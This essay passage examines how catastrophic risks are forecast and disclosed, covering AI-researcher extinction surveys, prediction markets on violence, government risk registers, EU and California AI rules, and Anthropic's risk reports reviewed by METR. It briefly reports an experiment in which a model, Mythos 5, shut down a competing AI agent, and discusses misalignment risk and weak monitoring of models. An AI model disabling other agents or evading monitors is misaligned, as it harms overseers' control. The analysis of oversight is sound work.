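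That study also shows that legislators can act on a forecast that leaves out pathways. The experts put the yearly risk at 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus. Their estimate fell to 0.4% if AI companies also protected their models against misuse and the law required DNA suppliers to screen customers and orders.

In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues compared forecasts with the results of an experiment. In a trial with 153 novices, 5.2% of those with access to AI models completed three core laboratory tasks, compared with 6.6% of those who had only the internet. The median forecaster had expected 27% and 12%. Virologists were the least accurate, at 40% and 30%, and superforecasters were the most accurate, at 16% and 8%.

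Skill at predicting a laboratory trial is only weak evidence of skill at predicting an epidemic. The most accurate forecasters put the chance of a large outbreak in 2028 at 0.18%, somewhat lower than the whole group's 0.3%, but there were only 15 of them. The whole group disagreed much more widely, with a quarter of forecasters putting the chance at 0.005% or less and another quarter at 1% or more, which is at least 200 times higher.

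Parry and colleagues write in their summary that most forecasters lowered their estimates after seeing the results, but by their own count 26 of the 65 who answered again did. Thirty kept their estimates and nine raised them. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%, so the summary could correctly have said that the median fell slightly.

### Half of which researchers?

The figures also depend on who answers. According to *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the median expert in the 2022 tournament gave a 6% chance of human extinction by 2100 from any cause, and the median superforecaster gave 1%. A survey of AI researchers has the further problem that most of the people invited do not reply.

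The research group AI Impacts has run the best-known surveys of this kind. In 2022 it invited about 4,300 people who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences, and 738 (about 17%) replied. In one question, it asked for the probability that "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. The median answer was 10%. In a widely watched 2023 talk, the technology critics Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin said that half of AI researchers believed there was at least a 10% chance of humans going extinct from our inability to control AI.

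That changes the result in two ways. It drops "disempowerment", which a researcher might think much more likely than extinction. It also presents half of those who answered as half of all researchers. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell pointed out that AI Impacts had asked only some of the participants this question and that 162 people had answered, so the claim rested on the answers of about 81 people.

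The next survey was much larger. Katja Grace and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, report 2,778 responses from people who had published at six leading venues, a response rate of 15%. They asked about extinction or disempowerment in three ways, with different participants answering each:

| Cause of extinction or disempowerment | Answers | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
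| Future AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Future AI advances, within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |

The third event is narrower than the first, since losing control is only one way AI advances could lead to catastrophe, yet respondents gave it a higher probability. Mentioning a specific cause apparently made the danger easier to imagine. Depending on the wording, between 38% and 51% of respondents gave a chance of at least 10%, so "half" is accurate only for the question that produced the highest answers. The means are two or three times the medians because some respondents gave very high numbers.

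The non-respondents could matter even more. If half of the 15% who replied gave an estimate of at least 10%, the share of everyone invited who would have done so could be anywhere from 7.5% to 92.5%. The true share is unlikely to be near either end, but the size of the sample does not narrow that range. "About half of the respondents to one question" is therefore a more accurate description of the result than "half of researchers".

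The wording of the question also affected the dates. Respondents gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047, but gave the same chance of full automation of every occupation only by 2116. AI that can do every task should be able to do every job, so the 69-year gap suggests that many respondents had no settled forecast.

The Forecasting Research Institute's panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public improves on a single survey because its members answer questions repeatedly over three years. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) reports when panellists expected AI to beat 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert's date was 2050 and the median superforecaster's was 2047. Both dates assume that such AI arrives this century, which excludes the longest forecasts. They are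 about two decades later than the AI 2027 group's dates, though the definitions differ. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the panel's separate forecasts for a catastrophe from any source that kills more than 10% of humanity and for one that AI directly causes.

Summaries of the panel's forecasts have also drawn criticism. One early question asked panellists to predict what percentage of the panel would say, at the end of 2030, that AI progress had been slow, moderate or rapid. Somebody who expects 30% of the panel to choose "rapid" may be almost sure that progress will not be rapid. Critics complained that the Forecasting Research Institute had presented the answers as the probabilities of the three outcomes. The institute revised both the report and the post, according to the comments under *Introducing LEAP*. Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, has since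 complained in *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) that another of the panel's summaries lost the nuance of the full report. That summary covered when AI would beat superforecasters, a subject in which Good Judgment has a commercial interest. In both cases critics could make their argument because the institute had published the full report.

### Markets that pay out on violence

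In a prediction market, traders buy a contract that pays $1 if an event happens, and a price of 30 cents suggests that they think it has about a 30% chance. The price reflects what traders know because people with information about the event have a reason to trade on it. If the event is an attack, those people could include the attackers, who would then profit from their own plans.

In 2003 the Pentagon's research agency was preparing the Policy Analysis Market, which would have let people trade on political, economic and military developments in the Middle East. Sample screens on its website included the assassination of Yasser Arafat and the overthrow of the Jordanian monarchy. On 28 July Senators Ron Wyden and Byron Dorgan denounced it as a "federal betting parlor on atrocities and terrorism". The Pentagon cancelled it the next day, before anyone had made a trade.

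The economist Robin Hanson, who helped design the project, has long argued that the examples misrepresented it because it was mostly about broader trends. The stakes would also have been small, which would have limited how much terrorists could profit from their own attacks. Somebody who buys 10,000 contracts at 5 cents each spends $500 and makes $9,500 if the attack succeeds. This would not pay for a large plot, but it could reward one person with a gun. The danger is greater in a market with millions of dollars at stake.

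A public price can also reveal a secret. If soldiers who know about a planned raid buy contracts on it, the price rises and the forecast improves, but the target can also see the price rise. In January 2026 an anonymous account on Polymarket, a cryptocurrency-based prediction market, made more than $400,000 from bets that Nicolás Maduro would lose power in Venezuela, some placed hours before American forces captured him. Anyone could inspect the trades, but the site did not show who had made them or why.

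In 2010 the US Congress gave the Commodity Futures Trading Commission the power to prohibit contracts on war, terrorism and assassination that it finds contrary to the public interest, and in 2011 the commission adopted a rule barring the exchanges it regulates from listing them. The rule does little about markets that operate from abroad. It also does not distinguish between contracts on events that one person could bring about, such as an assassination, and contracts on outcomes that hardly any trader could influence, such as the number of countries with nuclear weapons in 2035. The argument for a ban is much stronger for the first kind.

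Metaculus avoids most of the difficulty because its forecasters do not bet against one another. The nuclear tournament's prize fund was less than $3,000, and winners earned their share by being accurate over many questions. Someone with inside knowledge could still reveal it but has little to gain. Readers can also see the forecasters' comments on Metaculus, while a market shows only prices and trades.

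### A public register and a clock

Governments have information that no tournament can match, but they publish a much smaller share of what they know. Britain's National Risk Register, first published in 2008, is the public version of a classified assessment. It plots each risk on a grid by likelihood and impact, and the government omits or condenses some of the most sensitive material.

The position on the grid describes a "reasonable worst case", the worst version of the event that officials consider plausible after setting aside highly unlikely variations. In the 2023 edition, the reasonable worst case for a pandemic was up to 840,000 deaths in the United Kingdom, with a likelihood of between 5% and 25% over the period of the assessment. That likelihood applies only to the worst-case scenario. A milder pandemic would be more likely, so a reader who takes the figure as the chance of any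 pandemic will underestimate the risk.

The likelihood bands are wide, however, and the highest level of impact starts at about 1,000 deaths. An accident that killed 2,000 people and a pandemic that killed 840,000 could appear in the same row. A hospital manager can learn what to plan for, and an outsider can notice when a risk moves from one edition to the next, but nobody outside government can check why it moved, because the evidence is in the classified version. That secrecy is reasonable for terrorism, but the government could publish its calculations for floods and pandemics, where an attacker would gain very little from them.

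The Doomsday Clock gives the public even less to check. The *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, a magazine founded by scientists who had worked on the atomic bomb, has used it since 1947 to show how close its experts think humanity is to destroying itself. In January 2026 the experts set it to 85 seconds to midnight, the closest ever. They publish their reasons, which readers can dispute, but no probability or date. The move from 89 seconds to 85 does not correspond to any particular increase in risk.

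The clock also did not move during the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, probably the closest the world has come to nuclear war. It stood at seven minutes to midnight before the crisis, and the *Bulletin* moved it back to twelve in 1963, after the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit nuclear tests. The clock is meant to reflect long-term trends, and its defenders can reply that the crisis was over within two weeks. For the same reason, it would not have helped somebody in London in March 2022 decide whether to leave.

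## What AI developers publish and redact about predicted risks

A company that forecasts what its next AI model could do is also building that model, whereas a government that keeps a risk assessment secret usually did not create the risk. The company also holds most of the evidence. Three groups can calculate an asteroid's orbit from the same data, but nobody outside the company has its unreleased models or training records. The closest precedent is the Atomic Energy Commission, which promoted nuclear reactors while it regulated them.

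The Commission only wanted its accident figures to look small, but an AI company may also gain from looking dangerous, since a dangerous model is usually a powerful one. *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (Axios, September 2026) described how both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public. They had to convince investors that they were growing fast and governments that their models were not too risky. OpenAI had just announced that its Astra model had reached a "critical" level of cybersecurity capability, and that only trusted testers would get its strongest cybersecurity abilities at first. The announcement was both a warning and good advertising. A reader who distrusts a reactor agency can revise its figures upwards, but it is harder to know which way to correct an AI company's.

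Companies sometimes act against their commercial interests. In a reply to a critic, reproduced in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company had Mythos-class models in February 2026 but waited to release them generally until June, when it had stronger safeguards. He said Anthropic probably lost much of a several-month lead by waiting. But readers can't judge a particular risk estimate by a company's general record, so they need rules about what the company must show them.

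### The European code of practice

The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risk". The voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, sets out one way to meet those duties. Unusually, its safety and security chapter requires signatories to make forecasts about their own products.

Each signatory must divide at least four risks into tiers, mainly according to what a model can do. These four are chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control over the AI. The signatory then estimates when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of its models has reached. The estimate can be a range of dates or a probability distribution, and can draw on surveys and on forecasts made with other companies. The signatory must justify the estimate and state its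 assumptions and uncertainties.

A range of dates is a weak requirement because a company could write "late 2026 or early 2027", as Anthropic did in its prediction of powerful AI, without giving a probability. Signatories also estimate how likely and how severe each risk is for a given model, but they can use a label such as "moderate". Psychologists have found, since Sherman Kent's survey of his colleagues, that people interpret such labels differently.

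The European Commission's AI Office sees far more than the public does. Each company sends the Office its safety framework, which contains the dates, within five business days of confirming it. The company also sends a report on each new model by the time it releases the model in the EU, or up to 15 business days later if it sends an interim report first. Companies can't redact either document unless national security law requires it.

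The code requires companies to publish only summaries, and only if doing so is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. Companies can remove whatever would weaken their safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information. A published summary of a model report must describe the risk assessment results and the safeguards at a high level, but the code does not specifically require companies to publish their estimates of when they will reach the next tier. A company could therefore give the AI Office a full probability distribution for that date without publishing any estimate.

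An attacker would learn almost nothing useful from such a date. The main reason to hide it would be that rivals and investors could read it as a product schedule. That would harm the company, but it is a much weaker reason for secrecy than those that apply to a weapon design.

### California's law

California's Senate Bill 53, in force since January 2026, applies its most extensive requirements to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. They must publish a framework that explains, among other things, the thresholds they use to decide whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk, but they do not have to give dates. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident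 of certain kinds. If a developer changes its framework significantly, it must publish the new version and its reasons for the change within 30 days.

With each new model, these companies must also publish a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk and say how much outside evaluators were involved. They don't have to publish what the evaluators found. For models used only internally, they must send summaries of their risk assessments to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months. The state's public records law does not give citizens access to those summaries.

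In California, a company can redact its published documents to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as those same concerns allow, and keep the full text for five years. The European code does not require companies to explain gaps in the public version, but European regulators routinely see much more of the original than California's do.

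The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they were made in good faith and were reasonable at the time. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. This rule comes closest to addressing the failure of the 1975 reactor summary, which gave a misleading impression with correct numbers, but the good-faith exception would make such a case hard to win.

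### Anthropic's August report

Anthropic has gone further than either set of rules requires by publishing long risk reports and letting outsiders criticise them. Under its policy, it must publish one every three to six months, although Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, points out that the company can change the policy at any time. The report of 14 August 2026 covered Mythos 5 and an unreleased model called Model 2. According to ITmedia's *Mythos 5が「手段を選ばず」「人間を欺き」「競合排除」*, the report raised its rating of the risk from misalignment (AI behaviour that goes against people's intentions) from "very low" to "low". In one experiment, Mythos 5 had shut down a competing AI agent. Anyone who hears only that the risk is "low" will probably be reassured and miss that the rating went up.

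Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) makes its case through a chain of claims, many of which give probabilities in words rather than numbers. Two of these claims are that severe, pervasive, unnoticed misalignment is "very unlikely" and that, if such misalignment exists, safeguards are "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe. The combined risk depends heavily on what those words mean. If they mean 5% and 60%, there is a 2% chance that such misalignment exists and the safeguards would fail. If they mean 1% and 80%, the chance is 0.2%.

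Anthropic sent the internal version to METR. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed, as a best guess, that the risk of catastrophe was low as of July. But they thought the main reason was the models' limited abilities, and gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

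This disagreement about the reasons matters a great deal for any forecast. If a model is safe because it was trained well, the next one may be safe too, but if it is safe because it isn't capable enough to cause a catastrophe, that reassurance no longer holds once a more capable model arrives, perhaps within months.

The internal version also contained examples that Anthropic had left out of the public one. After reading them, the reviewers thought that Anthropic's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Leaving out these examples made the public report less detailed, and it would also have led even careful readers to be too optimistic about the monitoring.

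Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it, but did neither. The reviewers did not change any conclusions in response to the company's comments. However, they worked only from the internal report and did not check its evidence against the company's records.

Such criticism has had some effect. In May 2026 METR found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk from AI automating the company's research was "very low". Anthropic agreed to change the report, and METR published both its original review and an updated one so that readers could see what the company had changed.

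### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

The August report also covered AI that speeds up AI research. Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that Anthropic has set a threshold, the point at which AI helps it make two years of progress in one. By the time it reaches that threshold, Anthropic plans to be monitoring everything that happens in its own AI development and to have made its models harder to steal.

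Anthropic's public report in August described the speed-up from AI as significant, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version, in which the company's central estimate was just below 2. The company thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one of the main indicators implied a factor of 1.97.

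When a best guess is just below a threshold, the true value may well be above it. Suppose a company's estimate is 1.9, the threshold is 2, and the error follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.3. There is then a 37% chance that the true figure is above 2. A company that wrote "Not yet by a factor of 2" would be reporting its best guess accurately but leaving out that chance. California's ban on misleading statements probably would not cover a sentence like this, because the company could reasonably argue that it had reported its central estimate in good faith.

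METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR's verdict that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". Publishing the omitted possibility that the models had already crossed the threshold would not have given competitors any technical help, since it reveals nothing about how Anthropic trains them.

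METR published its own measurement of the speed-up on the same day as that review. The original ran to about 100 pages, and Anthropic redacted it heavily, but had a better argument for doing so. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said the details were commercially sensitive and could give others "a roadmap" for going faster, which would increase the risks METR was worried about.

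Both reasons for the redactions can be true, and they are hard to separate because anything that would help a rival go faster would also cost Anthropic money. Only someone who has seen the redacted passages can judge whether the danger alone would justify withholding them. Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, would have preferred fewer redactions but accepts them as a condition of getting the report. He also supports a suggestion that Congress subpoena the full version.

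METR limited the damage from redactions by publishing a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. It warned that some redactions were hard to describe without revealing the redacted information. It also said that much of the redacted evidence could be interpreted in more than one way, so publishing it would not necessarily settle the argument. Readers can still check part of the case, including the estimate that Anthropic's models have improved on a combined index of test scores 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

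METR raised fewer objections in its earlier reviews of such reports. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) judged the redactions justified on balance and accurately marked. In March 2026, METR saw five passages that were missing from the public version of another report. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, stated that no redacted information was important to its conclusions except where noted. Much more was redacted from the later assessment, probably because METR had deeper access, which improves an assessment but also gives the company more to withhold.

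The material METR saw included Anthropic's forecasts of how a future model would score on various measures. These are ordinary, checkable forecasts, but they are not public. Anthropic could publish their hashes now and the text when the model comes out, a staged approach it already uses for software flaws. Competitors would learn nothing before the release, and outsiders could then see how well the company predicts its own models.

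### Terms for outside assessors

Contracts decide what an assessor can publish. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, Reuters had reported that both Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what outside reviewers published, because they feared leaks of trade secrets. The terms they had settled on by the end of 2026 varied a good deal:

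| Arrangement | Permission to publish | Redactions |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's summer pilot, with METR and Redwood Research | A broad summary only | OpenAI could redact, and the assessors could not independently disclose that it had |
| OpenAI's embedded assessors, from November | No approval needed, but OpenAI can request a delay | OpenAI can remove confidential information |
| Anthropic, first tier | Anthropic must approve | Anthropic can block the whole report |
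| Anthropic, second tier | No approval needed | The assessor can challenge them publicly |
| Anthropic, third tier | No approval needed | Anthropic can require narrow ones, and the assessor can challenge them publicly |

METR is in Anthropic's third tier. Six of its staff have company computers, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk teams, but they can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, is in the first tier. It is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the August report, and needs Anthropic's approval to publish its review. Some caution is reasonable, since a review of a weapons chapter could contain the pathway to harm. But Anthropic can also block the review's conclusion, and conclusions are rarely dangerous in themselves.

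OpenAI's terms for outside evaluators improved during the year. In the pilot, METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher for three weeks. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that OpenAI received 61 pages and the public received the summary. In mid-November, the company announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, under which each organization publishes independently within an agreed scope.

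An assessor's most valuable right in these contracts may be to say that a conclusion depends on something the company has removed. Without it, readers can't distinguish a weak argument from a strong one with its best evidence missing. The right to challenge a redaction publicly is also useful, but an assessor who can't reveal the hidden text can't show readers why the company was wrong to hide it.

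Astronomers who review an impact forecast can't stop its author from publishing. In AI, the company whose product is under review has power over the reviewers, because it chooses them and can presumably decline to invite them back. METR takes no payment for its assessments, according to KSL, but AI companies give it free use of their models and the access it needs to do this work. A regulator that receives unredacted reports, as the AI Office does under the European code, could check a sample of the redactions without depending on the company's goodwill.

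### The December statement on cryptography

On 5 December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic issued a joint statement about weaknesses in cryptography. It disclosed a finding rather than a forecast, and gave no probability or date for an attack. The companies said that the weaknesses were not "an immediate threat to the public" and did not affect the new American standards for post-quantum cryptography, which are designed to withstand quantum computers. They named no algorithms and withheld their methods. They had already told the US government about the weaknesses and consulted it about what to disclose and when.

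Anthropic had been much more open in July, when its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) named two algorithms and described how to attack them. One was HAWK, a proposed scheme for digital signatures. The other was AES, the most widely used cipher of its type, in a reduced version with fewer rounds of scrambling. Publishing the details endangered nobody because neither attack affected any system in use, whereas the December weaknesses are in cryptography that people rely on now.

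The best argument for the partial release is that most defenders can act without the details, while an attacker would gain a great deal from the method. Defenders are advised to move to the new standards, whichever old algorithm turns out to be weak. The companies took this advice seriously enough to bring their own move forward from several years away to the first half of 2027. Complete silence would have been safer only if nobody else was likely to find the weaknesses, but two companies had separately found some within months.

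Shafi Goldwasser, a Turing Award-winning cryptographer, wrote that week in favour of careful disclosure but against slowing research, because nobody can assume such discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. Defenders who stop looking would fall behind. Her argument supports continuing the work and warning people about it, but it does not settle how much to withhold. If rivals are close to the same discovery, hiding the details protects people only briefly.

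The announcement also creates an attention hazard, because other laboratories and governments can learn from it that advanced AI models can find such weaknesses. The July results had already strongly suggested this, but they concerned algorithms that nobody depended on.

Withholding the names also harms defenders. A bank with thousands of systems has to replace them in some order, and can't start with the most vulnerable if it doesn't know which they are. People who own something that depends on cryptography may fear that it is no longer secure. Bitcoin's price fell sharply, and the *Financial Times*, rather than the companies, reported that the findings did not break RSA-2048, a standard used in online finance. The companies could have said that some widely used algorithms were unaffected, much as Google did for parts of blockchain technology in March.

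Outsiders can't check the claim either. Anyone can test a practical attack by running the code on a sample, and Google had offered a zero-knowledge proof for its own hidden circuits. OpenAI and Anthropic published nothing comparable. Britain's cybersecurity agency, which the US government had briefed, did confirm that the discovery was new and valid and concerned algorithms in use. This is good evidence that the weaknesses are real, but it doesn't help academic cryptographers learn from them. In July, the cryptographer Matthew Green argued that AI had become good at breaking codes at the best possible time, while the world was choosing new standards (quoted in Willison, 2026). He hoped that the published literature would become more robust as a result, but secret findings can't contribute to that.

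News reports soon changed the companies' message. Czech public television's *OpenAI a Anthropic zrychlí zavádění pojistek před zneužitím svých systémů AI* (ČT24) led with the companies' safeguards against misuse of their AI instead of the weaknesses. The next day, *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026), an AFP report in Khaleej Times, quoted the companies as saying that slowing research would not stop adversaries. The companies were paraphrasing Goldwasser, whom the report did not mention. AFP took the remark as apparent confirmation that the companies were continuing their tests, although the *New York Times* had reported that the National Security Agency had asked them to suspend such research. The companies' statement did not mention that request.

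The word "immediate" is the most likely to cause trouble later because it could mean days or years, and a company that plans to replace its encryption in 2030 needs to know which. OpenAI and Anthropic could have added a forecast, such as the chance that somebody else will have a working attack by the end of 2027, without helping anyone build one. They could also have set a date for publishing the methods, after the most important systems have switched to new encryption, and released a hash of them in the meantime.
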